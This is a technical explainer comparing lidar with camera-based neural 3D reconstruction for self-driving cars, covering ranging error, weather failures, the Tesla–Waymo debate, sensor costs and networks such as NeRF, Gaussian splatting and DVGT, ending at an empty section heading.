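# Camera-based 3D reconstruction as a replacement for lidar in self-driving cars: the sim-to-real gap, hallucinated geometry and the safety case

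## How lidar and cameras find distance

Camera-based 3D reconstruction estimates a scene's three-dimensional shape from camera images. In a self-driving car, a trained neural network makes this estimate. Carmakers disagree about whether such a network can replace lidar, a sensor that finds distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. Both methods give the car the positions, in metres, of the things around it, but they rely on different physical processes and so fail in different ways.

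Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, which the planning software uses to steer and brake. A self-driving car must detect lane markings, traffic signs, pedestrians, other vehicles and fixed obstacles, and estimate its own position and motion, according to *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Viktor and Kiss, 2026). How much a perception error matters depends partly on whether a person is there to catch it. The usual scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car can control both steering and speed, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving and "must constantly supervise", in the words of a chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task, which includes crash avoidance under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions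 for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind the scale. A Level 3 car may still need the person to take over, but a Level 4 driverless taxi has no driver who could do so.

### Timing an echo

A lidar fires a pulse of infrared light lasting a few nanoseconds and waits for some of it to scatter back. If the echo arrives after a time t, and c is the speed of light, the distance is

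R = ct/2

with the 2 there because the light travels out and back. An echo from 100 metres away returns after about 667 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres. Some designs modulate a continuous beam instead, but Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, describes direct timing as the most popular method. Most automotive units sweep the beam across the scene and repeat the measurement in one direction after another. Each echo gives a distance along a known direction, hence a point in space, and the collection of points is a point cloud. The OT128, a rotating lidar that the manufacturer Hesai sells for robotaxis, produces about 3.5 million points a second.

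The manual for that sensor (Hesai, 2023) gives a typical range accuracy of ±3 centimetres from 3 to 200 metres, which implies timing accurate to about a fifth of a nanosecond. This is the manufacturer's figure, but other measurements have found errors of the same order of magnitude. Haider, Cho and colleagues (*Performance Evaluation of MEMS-Based Automotive LiDAR Sensor and Its Simulation Model*, 2023) tested a smaller lidar against a reference instrument and found errors below 2 centimetres, including 1.4 centimetres for a car parked 20 metres away in daylight. The team included staff from the company that makes the sensor, and everything in the tests was stationary.

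A lidar's accuracy is different from its resolution. *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (Jiang, Holzel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lidar with 4-nanosecond pulses cannot separate two surfaces less than 60 centimetres apart along the same beam, however precisely it can measure the distance to either one alone.

Radar works on the same principle with radio waves, and it also directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. It performs well in bad weather, but its picture of the scene is much coarser than a lidar's or a camera's.

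### Why one image leaves distance open

A camera records the direction light arrives from but not how far it has travelled. An object of height H at distance Z is fH/Z pixels tall in the image, where f is the focal length of the lens in pixels. With f = 2,000, a 1.8-metre adult standing 60 metres away is 60 pixels tall, and so is a 1.2-metre child standing 40 metres away. The image gives only the ratio of size to distance, so for a given size in the image, distance is proportional to the object's real size (*Size-to-depth*, 2018). *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (2014), an early paper on estimating depth with neural networks, states the general case that infinitely many scenes could have produced any one image.

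People can still judge distance in photographs because real scenes have predictable structure. *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) lists the cues that experiments on human vision have identified. Near objects hide far ones, distant objects look hazier, and an object's height in the picture helps show how far away it is. The last cue is easy to quantify. If a camera sits 1.5 metres above a flat road, an object 100 metres ahead meets the road 30 pixels below the horizon, and one at 50 metres meets it 60 pixels below. The calculation is accurate only if its assumptions hold. A bump that tips the camera by a tenth of a degree shifts the image by about 3.5 pixels, enough to turn an estimate of 100 metres into 113 if the software does not correct for it.

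Engineers once wrote such rules by hand. Modern networks learn the cues from large collections of images, as *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) explains, and the learned versions are more robust and generalise better. The paper also distinguishes metric depth, which is in metres, from relative depth, which gives the layout of a scene only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown offset. If D is a valid relative depth map, so is αD + β, where α is the scale and β is the offset. A relative depth map can therefore look flawless but be useless for deciding when to brake, because it doesn't give the distance to an obstacle in metres.

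A moving camera also provides distance cues, because near objects shift more than far ones between pictures taken from different positions. Two images from a single camera do not fix the absolute scale, as *Self-Supervised Monocular Scene Flow Estimation* (2020) notes, so something else, such as the car's wheel sensors, has to measure how far the camera moved. The geometry also assumes that the object stayed still. The cue is weakest straight ahead, because objects on the line of travel hardly shift in the image as the car approaches them.

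### Two cameras and the error that grows with distance

Two cameras side by side avoid both the scale problem and the moving-object problem, since they take their pictures at the same instant from positions a known distance apart. Call that distance the baseline, B. A point at depth Z, offset sideways by X from the left camera, lands at fX/Z in the left image and at f(X − B)/Z in the right one. The difference between the two positions is the disparity:

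d = fB/Z, and therefore Z = fB/d

Nothing in the formula refers to what the object is. Now suppose that the matching software gets the disparity slightly wrong, by δd. Differentiating Z = fB/d gives a change in depth of (fB/d²)δd, and substituting fB/Z for d turns this into

δZ ≈ Z²δd/(fB)

Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the error. The matching error δd stays roughly constant because it comes from image noise and the matching algorithm. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) gives a value of about 0.1 pixel for the devices it covers, and Jiang and colleagues assume 0.2 pixel in their worked example.

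Huang (2026), in *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving*, describes a typical truck-mounted pair with f = 2,000 pixels and B = 0.3 metres. With a slightly cautious matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the formula gives these values, set beside the accuracy in Hesai's manual:

| Distance | Disparity | Stereo depth error | Lidar range error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 24 pixels | 0.26 m | 0.03 m |
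| 50 m | 12 pixels | 1.0 m | 0.03 m |
| 100 m | 6 pixels | 4.2 m | 0.03 m |
| 200 m | 3 pixels | 17 m | 0.03 m |

A small experiment in *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (2023) found the same pattern at short range. The lidar's average error stayed under 5 centimetres out to 8.5 metres, while the depth camera's error rose steadily with distance and reached 61 centimetres at 6 metres. These were not long-range automotive sensors, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures.

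Doubling the baseline halves the errors in the table, but the vehicle's width limits the baseline to around 2 metres, as *Depth Sensing Beyond LiDAR Range* (2020) observes. With a 2-metre baseline, the error at 100 metres would fall from 4.2 metres to about 0.6. Cameras that far apart are hard to keep exactly aligned on a vibrating car, and alignment matters since a small twist in the mounting shifts the disparity just as a matching error does. Jiang and colleagues, who work for the stereo-camera company NODAR, say that continuous recalibration by software has eased this problem.

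Huang instead pools hundreds of pixels from one vehicle into a single disparity estimate, which averages out much of the noise. Huang recommends stereo because it needs no object recognition, but this long-range method matches pixels only inside boxes that a neural network has drawn around detected objects. If the network misses an object, the method produces no distance for it, a limitation that Huang tends to pass over when arguing for stereo. Stereo matching also needs distinctive visual detail, so a blank wall or a repeating pattern such as a fence produces either no match or several.

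### Where lidar fails

Lidar has its own list of troubles, and much of it follows from one relation. In Guo's model the power that returns to the sensor from a matt surface is proportional to

ρ cos θ · e^(−2αR) / R²

where ρ is the fraction of light the surface reflects, θ the angle at which the beam strikes it, α the rate at which the air absorbs or scatters the light, and R the distance. The sensor registers an echo only when the signal stands well clear of the background, which by day consists mostly of sunlight; Guo sets the threshold at five times the noise. A weakening echo may therefore give a usable distance for a while and then give none at all.

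Lidar returns get sparser as well as weaker with distance. The OT128's beams are 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.125 degrees vertically at best, which leaves gaps of about 35 and 44 centimetres at 200 metres. At that distance, fewer than 20 points would land on the back of an ordinary car, compared with nearly 300 at 50 metres. A camera with the 2,000-pixel focal length used above would cover the same distant car with about 270 pixels, though lidar locates each point more accurately.

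Dark surfaces return less light, and *SurfFill* (2025) notes that the measurement is lost when the echo is too weak to distinguish from noise. Hesai therefore states its 200-metre range for a target that reflects 10% of the light. However, in road tests at distances up to 100 metres, *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* found that a black car gave weaker echoes than a white car of the same model but almost the same number of points. The angle of the surface can also affect accuracy. *Self-Supervised Depth Correction of Lidar Measurements from Map Consistency Loss* (2023) found errors of up to 10 centimetres when the beam struck a board at a grazing angle of about 80 degrees, and larger errors on the board's black side.

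Fog weakens the echo through the exponential term. With α = 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 130 metres, only 5% of the light survives the round trip to an object 50 metres away, and 0.25% survives at 100 metres. The droplets also scatter light back to the sensor. When that light is stronger than the echo from the real object, the sensor reports a nearer point where there is no object, as *FogDrive* (2026) describes. Car radar passes through fog almost unaffected because its waves are about 4 millimetres long, while the droplets are at most about 40 micrometres across.

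For *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) drove a lidar-equipped car towards a stationary one on a test track in heavy fog. The detection software first found the stationary car at distances between 27 and 47 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 27 metres in about two seconds. Sometimes the software missed the car or reported a clump of fog as an object, and its confidence scores did not indicate either error.

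Rain has a similar effect. *Performance of Mobile LiDAR in Real Road Driving Conditions* reports that drops block some pulses and reflect others, so the point cloud has fewer points and some of them appear at the distance of a raindrop. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* cites a simulation in which very heavy rain, 45 millimetres an hour, cut the number of points by 45% and the recognition distance by about 30%. Spray from the road adds similar false points, and researchers have built datasets to train filters that remove them.

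Sources disagree on whether cameras do better in such weather. Huang cites a comparison in which lidar kept 40% of its valid data in heavy rain and 20% in fog, while stereo cameras kept 70% in both. *Empirical Analysis* says that lidar is relatively robust, while rain, fog, darkness and direct sun affect cameras significantly. Huang's figures don't settle the disagreement because they are second-hand and count valid measurements, which indicates little about their accuracy.

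Glass and polished surfaces cause a different failure, in which strong light returns by the wrong path. Much of a pulse passes through a window, leaving a "measurement void" at the pane, as *GRAR* (2026) calls it. Part of the pulse may bounce off the glass to another object and return the same way, so the sensor places a ghost of that object behind the glass. A fixed scanner with an all-round view can check for ghosts by comparing them with the real objects. According to *Ghost-FWL* (2026), this check often fails on a moving vehicle because the real object is outside the field of view. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (Gump, Henley and colleagues, 2026) shows that in some compact new lidars, light from a very bright reflector can also spill across the detector, creating false objects and hiding real ones.

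A dirty cover is just as serious. In the automotive tests with the two cars, a full coat of mud removed 99.9% of the points. An oncoming car's lidar caused heavy interference at 1 metre but little at 3 metres. People can also interfere with lidar on purpose, and *Navigating Threats* (2024) surveys physical attacks on lidar perception.

### Measured and inferred distance

A point cloud has no labels, so a trained network is again needed to decide whether a cluster of points is a cyclist or a parked van, and a car with lidar can make all the mistakes that such networks make. The network's output also depends on accurate distances. When Haider and colleagues shifted the points on a test car by 0.8 metres, the detector's score for matching the car's true orientation fell from 98.8% to zero.

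Lidar needs no training to measure distance. A pulse that hits a sofa lying on a motorway returns after the same interval whether or not anyone has ever photographed a sofa on a motorway. Plain stereo matching also measures distance without training wherever it finds a true match. These measurements can be wrong, but they don't depend on what training data made likely. A network that estimates depth from a single image, or fills in a blank wall where stereo found nothing to match, infers the distance that its training images make most plausible for that kind of picture. The result may be very good on familiar scenes, but Huang warns that the network can fail silently on unfamiliar objects.

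## The case for dropping lidar, and the replies

A company that drops lidar from its cars relies on inferred distances instead of measured ones. Tesla has made that choice for every car it sells. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, argues that a safe driverless service needs more than cameras. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "replacing lidar" can refer to several jobs.

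### Three jobs for one sensor

A company can use lidar in three ways, and can drop any one of them while keeping the others. Lidar can measure distances as the car drives. It can also provide training labels, with a small fleet of data-collection cars recording the distance a network should predict for each pixel. And engineers can use it as the reference in a test, by driving a car with both kinds of sensor and measuring how far the camera's distances differ from the lidar's.

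Most camera-only research removes lidar from the car but still uses it for training and evaluation. The driving model in the 2014 paper on estimating depth with neural networks was trained on laser measurements and scored against them, and researchers have largely worked that way since. Some later networks, such as the one in *Self-Supervised Monocular Scene Flow Estimation*, learn from unlabelled video, but the benchmark used to score that network still took its reference depths from lidar. Industry does much the same. Web Directions' *Physical AI that Moves the World*, a summary of an interview with the heads of the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition, describes lidar as a development tool that provides depth for each pixel, which a cheaper camera-only production system then learns to estimate.

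A network built this way can run without lidar, but it still depends on lidar data for training and testing, so it shares lidar's blind spots. Where the laser passed through a window and returned nothing, the network has no label to learn from, and the test has no reference value for catching its error.

Outsiders know only part of how Tesla uses lidar. In May 2024 the sensor maker Luminar told its shareholders that Tesla had been its largest lidar customer in the first quarter. Bloomberg put the purchases at about $2 million. TimesLIVE (2024) noted that the cars Tesla sells have no lidar and that it was unclear where the sensors had gone. Optics & Photonics News found the order unsurprising, since Tesla was already known to use lidar to test and validate its vision data. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on X, in a post that Teslarati reproduces: "We don't need them even for that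 anymore." Tom Fennimore, then Luminar's chief financial officer, said only that Tesla had ordered before, as InsideEVs reported.

By writing "anymore", Musk acknowledged the earlier use. Taken at face value, his post means that Tesla has stopped using lidar even as a reference, which is further than most researchers have gone. If so, it is unclear what independent measurement its engineers use to check the camera distances. In the conference talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), the head of Tesla's AI team, showed 3D scenes that a network had built from the car's cameras alone. He called them "geometrically correct" but did not say what Tesla had compared them with.

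### People drive with their eyes

Supporters of dropping lidar argue that people drive by sight, so images must contain enough information for driving, and that a neural network can extract it. They add that any further sensor raises costs, which slows the spread of the technology, and gives the software another input to reconcile when the sensors disagree.

The case for dropping lidar starts from the fact that people drive without lasers, and that engineers designed road signs, lane markings and brake lights for eyes. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports that Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepted this point in a talk to start-up founders in the summer of 2026. He called human driving a "proof of existence" and said cameras alone are a reasonable choice for a product that assists a driver or roughly matches one. But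 Waymo wants a car that is far safer than a person, and for that goal, he said, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early."

Tesla has a good answer to part of this. People crash for many reasons besides poor sight, and Elluswamy argues that a computer can beat them fairly easily because it never gets distracted. A system with ordinary eyesight and perfect attention could already drive much more safely than people do.

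A rough calculation shows where the two views differ. Let s be the share of human crashes in which even a fully attentive driver could not have seen the danger in time. A car with human-level sight and flawless attention would avoid all the others, so its crash rate could fall no lower than s times the human rate. If s is 10%, the car is at best ten times as safe as a human driver. It could match the 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes that Waymo reports only if s were 6% or less. Better sensing lowers s, which is one way to understand Dolgov's flattening curve.

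The calculation slightly underrates cameras. A car can watch every direction at once, which no driver can do, and it can slow down when it sees poorly, though this means longer or cancelled trips for passengers. The calculation also depends on the assumption that a camera and a car's computer match a human eye and brain, which human driving does not prove. Whether human-level safety is too low a bar depends on what regulators and the public will accept from a machine. Dolgov's higher target is Waymo's choice, though a sensible one for a company whose cars have nobody at the wheel.

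### What the images contain

Few people would dispute that a set of video streams contains enough information to drive by on a bright day with a clean lens. Bad light causes problems because a camera is passive and depends on the light reaching it from the scene. If a pedestrian in dark clothes reflects about as much light as the road behind, the difference between their pixels may be smaller than the sensor's noise, and later processing can't recover what the sensor never recorded. Direct sun drives pixels to their maximum value and erases the detail there. Dust and fog scatter light into the lens and reduce contrast. Lidar emits its own light, so it can work on an unlit street.

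Dolgov showed several such cases. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera image was almost blank, while the lidar picked out a pedestrian at the roadside. At night, people climbed over a concrete barrier onto a road, and children chased dogs across a street where neither lamps nor headlights lit them. Dolgov also described a Waymo car that caught a tree branch its wipers could not remove and used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

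These are real hazards, but Waymo chose the examples. A frame that looks black to an audience may still contain faint differences in the raw sensor values that a network can use. The fair test would be to run a good camera network on the same raw recordings.

Some of the claims for lidar are also overstated. Dolgov said that lidar and radar work just as well when the car is "driving into a blinding sunset", according to the transcript in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026). That is true of radar, but a low sun ahead can shorten lidar's range, and fog shortens it much more. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits radar, not lidar, with getting through heavy rain, fog and dust. So part of the objection to cameras is an argument for radar, which Tesla removed from its cars in 2021. The dark street is a better argument for lidar than sun glare or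 bad weather.

Tesla is still working on detection in the dark. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (Price, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk promoted a robotaxi update meant to detect animals in difficult night-time conditions. If the update works, the animals were already in the images and the earlier software failed to find them. That would support Tesla's view of what images contain, but it would also show how much a network can miss.

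### What a network can extract

Tesla's driving software is end-to-end, meaning that one large network turns camera video, navigation and the car's own motion into steering and acceleration. To show how hard this is, Elluswamy imagined seven 5-megapixel cameras and 30 seconds of history, which come to roughly two billion tokens (the small pieces into which such a network divides its input). The network must reduce these to two, steering and acceleration. It must also learn the right causes. If tree branches happened to move in many of the clips where drivers braked, the network could wrongly learn to brake for moving branches.

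Tesla's remedy is to train on recordings of rare situations from its customers' cars. Elluswamy offered two examples as evidence that the resulting system generalises. The first version shipped to China coped with narrow mountain roads, although Tesla had trained it on no Chinese data. In another clip, the car began to slow when the vehicle ahead was only starting to lose control, before that vehicle hit a barrier and came back across the road.

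In this design the 3D scene is an extra output, which engineers inspect when the car does something wrong. Tesla is therefore not trying to reproduce a lidar's point cloud, and not every error in camera depth is an error in driving. A car can brake in good time for a lorry without knowing whether the lorry is 96 or 100 metres away. But a correct manoeuvre gives little assurance that the reconstructed geometry is correct. Waymo objects to pure end-to-end systems because it is hard to understand how they reach a decision, and it runs a separate onboard check on every path its own software proposes.

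Dolgov's main worry about extraction is rare events. He spoke of an "exponential ladder of nines", in which each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times the effort of the one before. A fleet that drives 6 million miles a week and makes a dangerous perception error once in 100,000 miles would make 60 such errors a week. One more nine would reduce that to six. Early progress looks fast because the early steps take less effort, so a company that extrapolates from its demonstrations may pick a technology that stops improving before it is reliable enough.

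Musk describes the problem in nearly the same way, as the "march of the nines", and Elluswamy agrees that a system can drive perfectly for a year and then have one failure that ends the programme. The need for such high reliability does not by itself favour either sensor, because Waymo's networks have to reach it too. Waymo's claim that cameras level off sooner needs evidence, and the company offers less than its tone suggests. The published accounts of Dolgov's talk give no figures for the curve. Waymo writes that after 200 million miles "the data is clear", but cars with cameras, radar and lidar drove those miles, so they don't directly measure how the same cars would have done without lidar. Elluswamy's clips show what the network can do, but not how often it fails to do it.

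### What the sensor costs

Musk made his best-known attacks on lidar in 2019, when he called it "a fool's errand" and "expensive and unnecessary". Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand* quotes him alongside Dolgov's reply. Price was a serious objection then. KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong* reports that Hesai's chief executive aimed to cut costs by 99.5%. Hesai began work on a $500 unit in 2022 and put a $200 model, the ATX, into mass production in 2025. A 99.5% cut to $200 would imply a starting price of $40,000.

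Prices stayed low in 2026. Hesai shipped 729,673 lidars in the third quarter, according to its results announcement, *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* (刘, 2026) reports that the company's lidar division took in 978 million yuan, an average of about 1,340 yuan ($200) per unit. That average includes sensors for robots as well as cars. Longport's investors' note, *HSAI*, puts the ATX itself at around 1,000 yuan ($150). Even at these prices, the lidar division made an operating profit of 145 million yuan in the quarter.

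A $200 sensor costs a tenth of a cent per mile over 200,000 miles. A robotaxi carries several lidars, often of more expensive types, along with other sensors and computers. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo vehicle will soon cost around $60,000, about $20,000 more than Tesla's equivalent. If that is right, the difference is about 10 cents per mile over the same distance, which matters to a taxi business but is unlikely to determine whether it is viable. Dolgov warned that anyone who rejects lidar because of today's prices is relying on a number with "a fairly short shelf life".

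Lidar also has costs beyond its purchase price. Engineers have to mount the sensor, keep it clean and aligned, and write software for it, and Dolgov himself said that more sensors mean "higher complexity". Unlike a new entrant, Tesla also has to consider the cars it has already sold. By Elluswamy's count, its self-driving software runs on 1.3 million cars, none of which has lidar. If Tesla decided that driverless operation required lidar, it would have to refit those cars or tell their owners that they will always need to supervise. This gives Tesla a commercial reason to keep believing in cameras that has little to do with lidar's current price. For new cars, cost is now a much weaker argument for dropping lidar.

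### Where the companies stand

Neither Tesla nor Waymo changed its position in 2026. Tesla had dropped radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Its newest vehicle, the Cybercab, has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. In its August statement, Waymo called cameras "incredible" but insufficient, and presented the combination of cameras, lidar and radar as indispensable.

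Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, is between the two. Its current cars offer hands-free driving with cameras and radar, but the company has argued that cameras alone are not enough and is adding lidar to its R2 model. Castillo (2026) reports in *Rivian Doesn’t Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along* that employees will get the first lidar cars in late 2026 and customers will get them in 2027, and that the sensor now costs Rivian a few hundred dollars. Rivian also says that data from cars with lidar will help train the models in cars without it. Castillo, who owns two Rivians, takes this as a sign that the company will eventually drop lidar. It could equally mean that Rivian expects to use lidar only in cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road.

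Most large Chinese carmakers buy lidar for at least some models. Gasgoo's *Hesai wins BAIC LiDAR contract* gives the lidar supplier's own count of more than 160 models from over 40 brands, including China's ten best-selling ones. In November 2026 Hesai announced further orders from Geely, Great Wall, Leapmotor, Wuling and Chery. An order for one model does not commit a carmaker to lidar on the rest. XPeng fitted lidar to earlier cars but left it off the P7+ saloon, launched in late 2024. Other makers sell cars with or without lidar. According to Longport, it is now an option on some cars that cost 80,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $12,000 to $15,000).

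The Chinese market also hints at where carmakers think lidar matters most. Hesai's managers expect demand to grow as the industry moves from driver assistance to Level 3, and 刘 reports that they expect more cars to carry several lidars each. That fits Dolgov's concession that cameras are enough for driver assistance.

### Cars on the road by December 2026

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, at first with safety monitors in the cars. By June 2026 it was running cars with nobody at the controls in Austin, Houston and Dallas. According to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), Tesla announced on 3 September that the fleet had passed one million miles without a monitor on board, up from the 380,000 it had reported in late July. Between the two reports, the fleet averaged around 100,000 of these miles a week.

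On the same day, Tesla put the first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, refers to "a small number" of vehicles, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Caixin's *特斯拉无人驾驶出租车投入小批量运营 技术路线之争再起* (2026) reported a plan for several dozen cars and said that the launch had reopened the industry's debate about whether lidar is necessary. NHTSA opened an inquiry that day into how Tesla had certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, including whether Tesla treated some standards as not applying to the car. The inquiry does not name the choice of sensors as an issue.

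Dropping lidar is still a more consequential choice for the Cybercab, because it has no steering wheel and a passenger cannot take over. In Teslas with a steering wheel, the company can fall back on a human driver wherever the cameras prove inadequate.

Waymo operates on a much larger scale. By August 2026 it had driven about 220 million miles with no driver and was giving around half a million paid rides a week in 15 US cities. Its announced ride count has barely changed since March, but FutureSearch found that its driverless mileage rose from about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million by 24 November. At the November rate, Waymo takes a little over a day to match Tesla's first million driverless miles. About 300 of Waymo's new Ojai vehicles carry passengers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all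 riders in three US markets* (2026).

Waymo's lead shows that cars with lidar can support a large driverless service, but lidar may not be the reason for that lead, because the companies also differ in their maps, software and years of experience. Tesla's million miles show that a camera-only car can carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, which many critics had doubted. But a million miles is too few to reveal much about the rarest and worst accidents, since human drivers in the United States cover roughly 80 million miles for every road death.

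## How a network builds a 3D scene from camera images

Software can turn camera images into a 3D scene in two main ways. Scene fitting adjusts a 3D model of one place until images rendered from it match the recorded ones, which usually takes minutes or hours. One-pass prediction uses a network trained on many scenes to output the geometry of a new scene directly. A moving car needs one-pass prediction because fitting is too slow. Engineers still use fitted scenes to build driving simulators, and some driving networks use mathematics from scene fitting.

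### Fitting one scene at a time

The best-known fitting method is the neural radiance field, which Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues introduced in *NeRF* (2020). It is a small network that represents a single scene. Its input is a point in space and a viewing direction. Its output is a colour c and a density σ, which describes how strongly the material at that point blocks light. To draw one pixel, the software follows the pixel's line of sight into the scene, samples the network at a series of points along it and adds up the colours:

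C = Σ Tᵢαᵢcᵢ

Here αᵢ = 1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ) is the fraction of light that sample i blocks, δᵢ is the distance to the next sample, and Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁) is the fraction that gets past everything in front of sample i. If a patch of haze blocks 10% of the light and a van behind it blocks 90% of the rest, the haze contributes 10% of the pixel's colour, the van 81% and the background 9%.

The software then compares each drawn colour Ĉ with the recorded colour C, over many lines of sight r:

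L = Σ ‖Ĉ(r) − C(r)‖²

The photometric loss measures the difference between the rendered images and the recorded ones. The calculation is differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, and it adjusts the weights to reduce it. After many rounds, the density concentrates where a surface would be consistent with all the recorded views. The method needs the camera's position for every image, which separate software estimates first, and it assumes that nothing in the scene moves.

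*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) replaced the network with one to five million soft blobs, or Gaussians. Each blob has a position, an opacity, a colour that can vary with viewing direction, and a covariance matrix that sets its size, stretch and orientation. To draw an image, the software flattens the blobs onto the image plane, sorts them by distance and blends them from front to back. The blending uses the same sum as before, but αᵢ is now the opacity of blob i at that pixel. Because the software doesn't sample empty space, it can draw at least 30 full-HD images a second. Fitting is still slow, and the best results took 51 minutes of training.

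The assumption that nothing moves fails in traffic. *MADrive* (Karpikova, 2026) describes several methods that split a street into a fixed background and moving vehicles, then place the vehicles using tracked 3D boxes. The result also depends on the 3D points used to start the reconstruction. Kerbl and colleagues began with a sparse set that the camera-position software produces as a by-product, but Waabi, a self-driving company, starts its driving scenes from lidar points or from stereo matching across several views. A scene may therefore get much of its shape from lidar even if people view it only as camera images.

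### Why a good picture can have the wrong shape

The photometric loss compares colours but not distances, so a scene with the wrong shape can still reproduce every recorded picture perfectly. *NeRF++* (Zhang, Riegler and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem the shape-radiance ambiguity. For example, the software could model a street as a large dome around all the camera positions, made of a material that can show a different colour in every direction. If the dome showed the recorded colour along each camera's line of sight, the loss would be zero, even though the real street contains no dome.

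Mildenhall and colleagues made this kind of solution harder to reach. In their network, density depends only on position, and the viewing direction enters only near the end, through one small layer that affects the colour. This makes strong changes of colour with direction difficult to represent, so the network is more likely, though not certain, to reproduce the images using ordinary surfaces.

Engineers can also hold back some of the recorded images and check whether the fitted scene reproduces them. A dome would usually fail that test, but subtler errors can pass it. If the side of a van is uniformly white, a half-metre dent in the middle of the reconstructed side leaves most of its pixels white from every nearby viewpoint.

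Driving makes the problem worse because the cameras travel along a narrow path and see most things from similar angles. In the computer-vision workshop talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) showed ordinary Gaussian splatting on Tesla's footage. The images looked good near the recorded viewpoints but degraded further away. They would have degraded much less if the shapes had been right.

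### Predicting geometry in one pass

A one-pass network does its slow computation in advance, training on images from many drives paired with the correct geometry. Its weights then stay fixed when it processes a new scene. *DVGT* (Zuo, Xie et al., 2025) traces the current approach to DUSt3R (2024), a network that takes two images and outputs a point map, which gives every pixel a 3D position. Earlier software had to estimate the camera positions before reconstructing anything, but DUSt3R does not need them. VGGT (2025) extended the method to any number of images and predicts camera positions, depth and the tracks of individual points at the same time.

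*DriveVGGT* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why VGGT suits cars poorly. Carmakers point cameras in different directions to see all round the car with only a few, so neighbouring views barely overlap and offer little to match. VGGT also recovers geometry only at a relative scale. It compares every part of every image with every other part, so the computation grows with the square of the number of images.

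Jia and colleagues recover the scale from the known distances between the cameras. If the network places two cameras 0.1 units apart and the car's calibration records put them 1 metre apart, they multiply every distance in the scene by 10. This ties the scale to a physical measurement, but the result is sensitive to errors in the network's estimate of the spacing. An estimate 5% too small makes every distance about 5% too large, an error of about 1.5 metres for an object 30 metres away.

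DVGT, the Driving Visual Geometry Transformer, receives no camera calibration data. Its developers, at Tsinghua University, the University of Macau and the carmaker Xiaomi, wanted one network that would work on cars with different cameras. The model has 1.7 billion parameters and learns scale entirely from its training data.

The first stage is DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. It divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, here a list of 1,024 numbers that describes the patch. DVGT adds a token to each image to carry information about the car's motion, and marks every token with when the camera took the image.

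The tokens then pass through 24 blocks of attention, an operation in which the network calculates how relevant other tokens are to each token and mixes in their contents accordingly. Each block does this three times. A token first draws on the rest of its own image, then on the images that the other cameras took at the same moment, and finally on images from its own camera at other moments.

The three-way split greatly reduces computation. Eight cameras and 16 moments produce 128 images, but in the split design a token attends to the equivalent of only 1 + 8 + 16 = 25 images per block. DVGT processed such a batch in about 4 seconds, while a version with attention across all images took about 8 seconds but was more accurate.

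The network ends in two output stages, called heads. The point-map head converts the image tokens into three coordinates for every pixel. The pose head combines the motion tokens from all the cameras and predicts how far the car has moved and turned since the first image. All the coordinates are in metres and measured from the car's position when the first image was taken, so the network does not have to merge separate depth maps from each camera.

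### The loss and its confidence term

In training, DVGT's point-map loss compares each predicted map P̂ with its label P:

L = Σ ( ‖w(P̂ − P)‖ + ‖∇P̂ − ∇P‖ − 2 log w )

The middle term compares the differences between neighbouring pixels, which helps preserve the shape of surfaces and edges. A separate loss, with five times the weight, applies to the car's predicted motion.

The network predicts the factor w for each pixel along with its position. For a single pixel with error e, and without the middle term, the loss is we − 2 log w, which is smallest when w = 2/e. An error of 0.1 gives a w of 20, while an error of 4 gives a w of 0.5. A high w goes with a small expected error, so w works as a confidence score, although Zuo and colleagues call it an uncertainty.

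Substituting w = 2/e into the loss gives 2 log e plus a constant, so doubling a pixel's error adds the same penalty whether the error was 10 centimetres or 10 metres. This keeps a few pixels with very large errors from dominating the training, but it also means that training does relatively little to correct those errors. Because training compares predictions only with the labels, w can stay high where a label is wrong.

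### Where the labels come from

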